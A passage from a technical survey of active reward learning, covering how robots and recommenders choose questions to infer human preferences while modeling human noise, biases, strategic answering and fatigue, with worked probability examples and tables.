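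Even questions written to produce a particular bias can leave its cause unclear. Horter and colleagues use the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since the second group includes the first. They may have misjudged the probabilities, or they may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, in which case their answer could be reasonable. Asking again with the wording "a bank teller, whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" would help separate the two explanations.

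## Choosing questions that reveal values and errors together

Some reward learners already choose their own questions, mostly in robotics. In active preference learning, a robot shows a person two possible movements, asks which is better, and updates its beliefs before it picks the next pair. It usually describes each movement by a few features, such as its length and its distance from people. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the robot only has to learn the weights. Like ADO, it asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

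Psychologists use ADO because they don't know which choice model is right, but most of these robots assume one model. Even systems that measure people's confidence may use a fixed noise level when choosing a question. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which fits vibration patterns to each user's taste, asks users how confident they are in each choice. Users can only report their confidence after they choose, so the system uses one standard noise level to pick the next pair.

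### Better questions about values alone

A robot's surroundings limit what it can ask. If every route to a customer runs over asphalt or paving, no pair of routes can show whether a person minds the robot crossing grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot ask about imagined surroundings. The program draws several possible sets of weights from its current beliefs, plans the best route for each set, and finds the most informative pair of routes. It then changes the terrain and repeats the search to find the surroundings that produce the best question.

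In one study, researchers told 25 participants what the robot should avoid, so they could compare the learned rewards with the intended ones. After six questions, the rewards CRED learned had a median correlation with the intended ones of 0.97 for carrying things across a table and 0.78 for deliveries. The better of two other methods reached 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer.

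CRED uses the noisy-rational model with β fixed at 1. If someone tended to pick whichever route they saw first, it could only model this habit as a taste in terrain. The same search could look for surroundings where a biased and an unbiased person would choose differently, but Tung and colleagues did not try this.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, do allow for one kind of error, which is that people teaching a robot cannot attend to everything at once. Their robot starts with demonstrations and works out which features the teacher neglected. It discards what it had inferred about those features, aims its questions at them, and tells the person what to focus on. The choice model gives each feature l its own rationality parameter:

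P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β_l · w_l · (φ_l(A) − φ_l(B))))

Here φ_l is the amount of feature l in a movement and w_l is its weight. After asking the person to focus on the neglected features, the robot sets β_l to zero for every other feature.

In simulations, correcting the robot's starting beliefs improved the results by 13% on average after five questions. In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each led to significantly better rewards, and they helped more together. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features in this study, so they did not test whether the robot could find them.

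The robot assumes the values of β_l and never checks them. Suppose it asks someone to focus on its distance from people, then shows a movement that keeps farther away but passes over a laptop. If the extra distance is worth one unit to the person and the risk to the laptop costs three, they will reject this movement 88% of the time. The robot has set β_l for the laptop to zero, so it treats each rejection as evidence that the person wants it to come closer. Some participants may have answered this way. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves.

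### A separate β for each kind of feedback

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measures β instead of assuming it. It uses three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot partway along a route. Each type gets its own β, because steering a robot well may be much harder than recognising a good route.

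The tasks take place on a grid of coloured squares, where the reward for each step depends on the colour. To estimate β, the researchers show a person the rewards and ask for feedback that fits them. They do this for four sets of rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable. The learner then uses this β to infer a new set of rewards from five more pieces of feedback.

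When the simulated people were noisy-rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 if the people were very noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a high β makes mistakes look like strong evidence. For example, if an option is truly worth two units less than the alternative, the model gives a person a 12% chance of choosing it when β is 1, but only about a 0.005% chance when β is 5.

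Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people biases. They scored the results by regret, where 0 is as good as knowing the true rewards and 1 is as bad as acting at random. When people were both short-sighted and overly influenced by the most intense moment of a route, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly. Fitting β can therefore make up for some biases without modeling them, mostly by making the learner more cautious.

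Calibrating β on known rewards did not help with optimism, in which people overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimistic person varied from one set of rewards to another, so the calibrated value did not carry over well to unknown rewards. With extreme short-sightedness, the best β was stable and the model fitted the behaviour closely. But it fitted about equally well whatever the rewards were, so no single β could reveal the right ones.

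β also affects which questions are worth asking. Suppose a person likes one of four colours, all equally likely. They can choose among 16 routes, of which four each cross one of the colours and 12 cross none. The route with the liked colour is worth 1 and the others 0. With a β of 5, a demonstration provides 1.69 bits on average, while a comparison between two coloured routes provides 0.47. With a β of 1, the demonstration provides only 0.05 bits and the comparison 0.08, because a noisy person will usually demonstrate a route that crosses no colour at all. Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations.

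A wrong β can therefore do harm both when the learner picks a question and when it interprets the answer. To see which matters more, Ghosal and colleagues corrected β at one stage at a time. When people were very noisy in demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very precise in comparisons (β = 10), using the right β to choose questions was especially important, because the default β led the learner to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In another test, demonstrations were the most reliable type, and the learner overestimated β for all three types of feedback. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, so using the right β to interpret them mattered more.

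In the user study, seven people gave demonstrations under time pressure with slippery controls, then compared routes with no time limit. For each of five sets of rewards, the researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on the other four. This significantly improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback. But the learner chose from feedback recorded beforehand, and the 35 trials came from only seven people. The interface also made demonstrations hard on purpose, which favours a method that can tell the two types apart.

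### Learning the preference and the bias together

Ghosal and colleagues measure β first and learn the rewards afterwards. They suggest that a learner could instead estimate β from feedback about unknown rewards, by averaging over what those rewards might be. The same idea extends to any list of error models. If V stands for the person's values and E for the error model, the learner updates its beliefs about both after each answer:

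P(V, E | answers) ∝ P(V) · P(E) · product of P(answer | V, E) over all answers

Suppose a person prefers either A or B. They are either unbiased and pick the option they prefer 90% of the time, or biased and pick the first-listed option 90% of the time. All four combinations are equally likely at the start. The table shows the learner's beliefs after the person has chosen A twice.

| Explanation | A listed first both times | A listed first, then B listed first |
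|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, unbiased | 0.332 | 0.81 |
| Prefers B, unbiased | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Prefers A, picks the first option | 0.332 | 0.09 |
| Prefers B, picks the first option | 0.332 | 0.09 |
| **Total belief in A** | **0.66** | **0.90** |

If A is always shown first, repeated choices of A can only rule out an unbiased person who prefers B. The other three explanations stay equally likely, and the person prefers A in two of them, so the learner's probability that the person prefers A can never exceed two thirds. A learner that ignores the bias would reach 0.99 after two choices of A. Swapping the order makes the second choice of A informative, because someone who tends to pick the first option would probably have chosen B.

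A learner that ignores the bias also has no reason to swap. After the first answer, it expects 0.21 bits from the next question in either order. A joint learner can see the difference by splitting the expected information gain in two, using the chain rule of information theory:

I(V, E; answer) = I(V; answer) + I(E; answer | V)

I(V; answer) is the information the answer gives about the preference, and I(E; answer | V) is what the answer would add about the bias if the learner already knew the preference. Statisticians have long used the sum of these two terms to choose between models while estimating their parameters. *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (2019) credits it to Borth in 1975.

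The next table applies this after the person has chosen A once, when A was listed first. It includes a question with a known answer, such as a choice between $5 and $10, with the $10 listed second.

| Next question | Bits about the preference | Further bits about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair, same order | 0.009 | 0.075 |
| Same pair, order swapped | 0.130 | 0.341 |
| Known answer, listed second | 0.076 | 0.417 |

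A learner maximizing total information about the preference and the habit would ask the question with the known answer, which provides 0.49 bits, against 0.47 for the swapped pair. A learner maximizing information about the preference alone would swap the order. If the person had first chosen B, even though it was listed second, the best question about the preference would keep the order (0.24 bits, against 0.09 for swapping), because choosing B again would be a second choice against the habit.

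In this example, the answer is equally noisy under every explanation, so uncertainty sampling, which picks the question whose answer is least predictable, would also find the question with the most total information. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls this special case maximum entropy sampling.

*A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Feng and Marzouk, 2019) gives an example of how the two goals can conflict. Two measurements each depend on a different unknown, and raising a setting from 0 to 1 strengthens one measurement while weakening the other. The best setting is 1/2 for learning both unknowns and 1 for learning only the one of interest. Ignoring the other unknown does no harm in this example because it doesn't affect the useful measurement. Ignoring errors in human feedback is less safe, because a person's values and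 errors affect the same answer.

The result also depends on which explanations the learner considers. Suppose we added a type of person who 90% of the time picks the option they want less, and gave it the same starting probability as each other type. Belief in A would then stay at 0.5 whatever the order. The swap works only because we have ruled out such people and assumed that listing an option first does not make it worth more.

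### What each kind of question can isolate

The order swap is one case of a general method, which is to change one thing that should not affect the person's values and see whether their answers change.

| Question | What a change or mistake suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Noise | Whether a stable answer reflects a value or a bias |
| Same pair, reordered or reworded | A bias from position or wording | Whether the new wording changed the meaning |
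| Same pair with an added option | A context effect | Which of the answers reflects the person's values |
| Item with a known answer | The size and direction of an error | Whether the same error occurs elsewhere |

Questions that list the same two options in opposite orders are most useful together, because the answers separate the person's preference from the effect of order. Let g be the log odds of choosing A that come from the person's preference, and let b be the amount an option gains from being listed first. The log odds of choosing A are then g + b when A is first and g − b when B is first. Suppose that, over repeated questions, the person chooses A 88% of the time when it is first and 50% of the time when it is second. The log odds are about 2 and 0, so g and b are both about 1. Without the bias, the person would choose A about 73% of the time.

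g is still the product of β and the difference in value. As in induced-value experiments, items with known payoffs can separate the two, provided that the person's β is the same for both kinds of question.

Added options need a similar balance. If a decoy that resembles B but is slightly worse moves people towards B, the learner can also try a matching decoy for A. If the two decoys shift the log odds equally in opposite directions, averaging the two log odds cancels the shifts. But the decoy may also have helped the person notice something real about B, as in the model where people learn from comparing hotels. The learner would then need to ask about A and B again after giving the person better information about both.

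The number of such questions grows quickly. In the example with g and b, 20 answers in each order for a single pair would leave a standard error of about 0.4 on g. A practical learner would have to assume that b is the same for many pairs and estimate it from all of them, as psychologists do when they fit one discount rate to many choices about money.

Researchers have tried most of these questions separately. Fixed questionnaires have included repeats, researchers have fitted models of context effects to existing choices, and Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards with their seven participants. Other interventions change outcomes instead of questions, such as the forced failures that Biechy and colleagues simulated. Choosing among all four kinds of question by what they should reveal about values and errors is a proposal, and none of the reward learners described here has been tested with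 people in this way. Work on ADO gives some reason for caution, because scoring questions by what they reveal about models and parameters together did not consistently help in simulations.

### Errors that change from task to task

An error measured in one task may not occur in another. Ghosal and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges where a robot's moves will take it may plan a bad route but still judge a finished route correctly. A learner that transferred this bias from demonstrations to comparisons would correct a mistake the person was not making. The learner could instead give each task its own error model and let evidence from one task influence the others only weakly, which would be safer but need more questions per task.

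The learner's list of possible values can also be wrong. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose moral judgments followed decision trees, combined features in ways the learner's model did not include, or used information the learner lacked. The further these people were from the learner's assumptions, the worse active questions did compared with random ones. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* similarly found that the bias from adaptive questions grows with misspecification. Adding error models makes some of these mismatches less likely, but if an error model is flexible, the learner could also mistake an unusual value for a bias.

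### People who try to steer the learner

A person may also choose an answer to influence the next question. *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who did not enjoy a Hobbit film but says they did, to get more recommendations for similar fantasy films. In the paper's experiment, 21 people helped a program find the highest point of a curve that only they could see. The program asked for the height at one place at a time, and people often gave false answers to steer it in a better direction. With their answers, the program found high points faster than it did with true answers.

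Participants could also see the program's current estimate of the curve and how uncertain it was. In a small pilot without this information, participants steered the program much less well. Participants shared the program's goal, so their false answers helped it. But a learner that took such answers literally would have a false record of what the person thinks of each film or each point on the curve.

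Payment can give people a reason to mislead the learner. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) discusses a common way to measure attitudes to risk. For example, an experimenter might offer a person a choice between a coin toss for $1 and a sure 10 cents, then raise the sure amount by 10 cents at a time until the person takes it. The experimenter then pays out one of the person's choices at random. Someone who values the toss at 50 cents and answers honestly would accept 60 cents, for an expected payment of 51.7 cents. Holding out for 90 cents would raise their expected payment to 54.4 cents, and the experimenter would greatly overestimate how much they like the gamble.

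Echenique and Prasad show that, under fairly mild assumptions, people who value the gamble more will hold out for longer, so the experimenter can use the point where they stop to infer how much they really value it. Another solution makes the payment depend only on the final decision, so the experimenter can safely narrow down the amount by halving the range with each question. For more complicated preferences, removing the incentive to lie can require an enormous number of questions. Ray found little sign of manipulation in his experiments, but the motive could be stronger when the answers shape a system that someone will use for years. When many people train one system, each may also exaggerate to pull it towards their own preferences, the problem that *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses.

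A learner that infers values and errors together can treat strategic answering as another error model. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) built a learner that jointly infers what a person wants and how likely they are to be planning their answers to steer later questions. A "yes" from a person who plans means roughly "ask me about things like this next". In simulations and a user study, learning improved when people planned their answers and when the learner allowed for it. The learner chose its own questions, but it used Thompson sampling, which does not select questions to reveal the person's strategy.

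People may infer a learner's assumptions about them from its questions. Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, simulate a car buyer whose recommender wrongly assumes they want a car in a different price range. The simulated buyer infers this mistake from five questions and picks a comparison that corrects it. Whether real people make such inferences has not yet been tested. If they do, some might take a repeated question with the order swapped as a consistency check and deliberately repeat their earlier answer, which would hide both noise and bias.

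### Fatigue and the price of a question

Repeats and checks take time, and tired people make more mistakes. If the learner asks all its repeats at the end, it could mistake fatigue for lasting imprecision. Spreading items with known answers throughout the session would show whether β is falling. Explanations may also make questions less tiring. Merker and colleagues' participants reported a lower workload when the robot told them what to focus on, although this also limited what the robot could learn from their answers.

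*Beyond Labels* (2026) weighs the information from a question against the effort it takes to answer. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, while ranking several items can provide more but takes more effort. Ghosal and colleagues left this effort out of their method and suggest adding it.

The best question can change when we account for how long each one takes to answer. In the order-swap example, the swapped pair provides 0.130 bits about the preference and the item with a known answer provides 0.076. If comparing A and B takes 20 seconds because the texts are long, and choosing between $5 and $10 takes five seconds, the item with a known answer provides more than twice as much information per second.

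At the start, however, the known item would reveal nothing about whether the person prefers A or B. A learner that chose each question only for what its answer would reveal about values would never begin with it. But asking it first would raise the expected information from the next question about A and B from 0.15 to 0.22 bits. With only two questions to ask about this preference, the learner would do better to ask about A and B twice, swapping the order the second time, which would provide an expected 0.27 bits in total. Items like the known one are more useful when the same bias affects many later answers.
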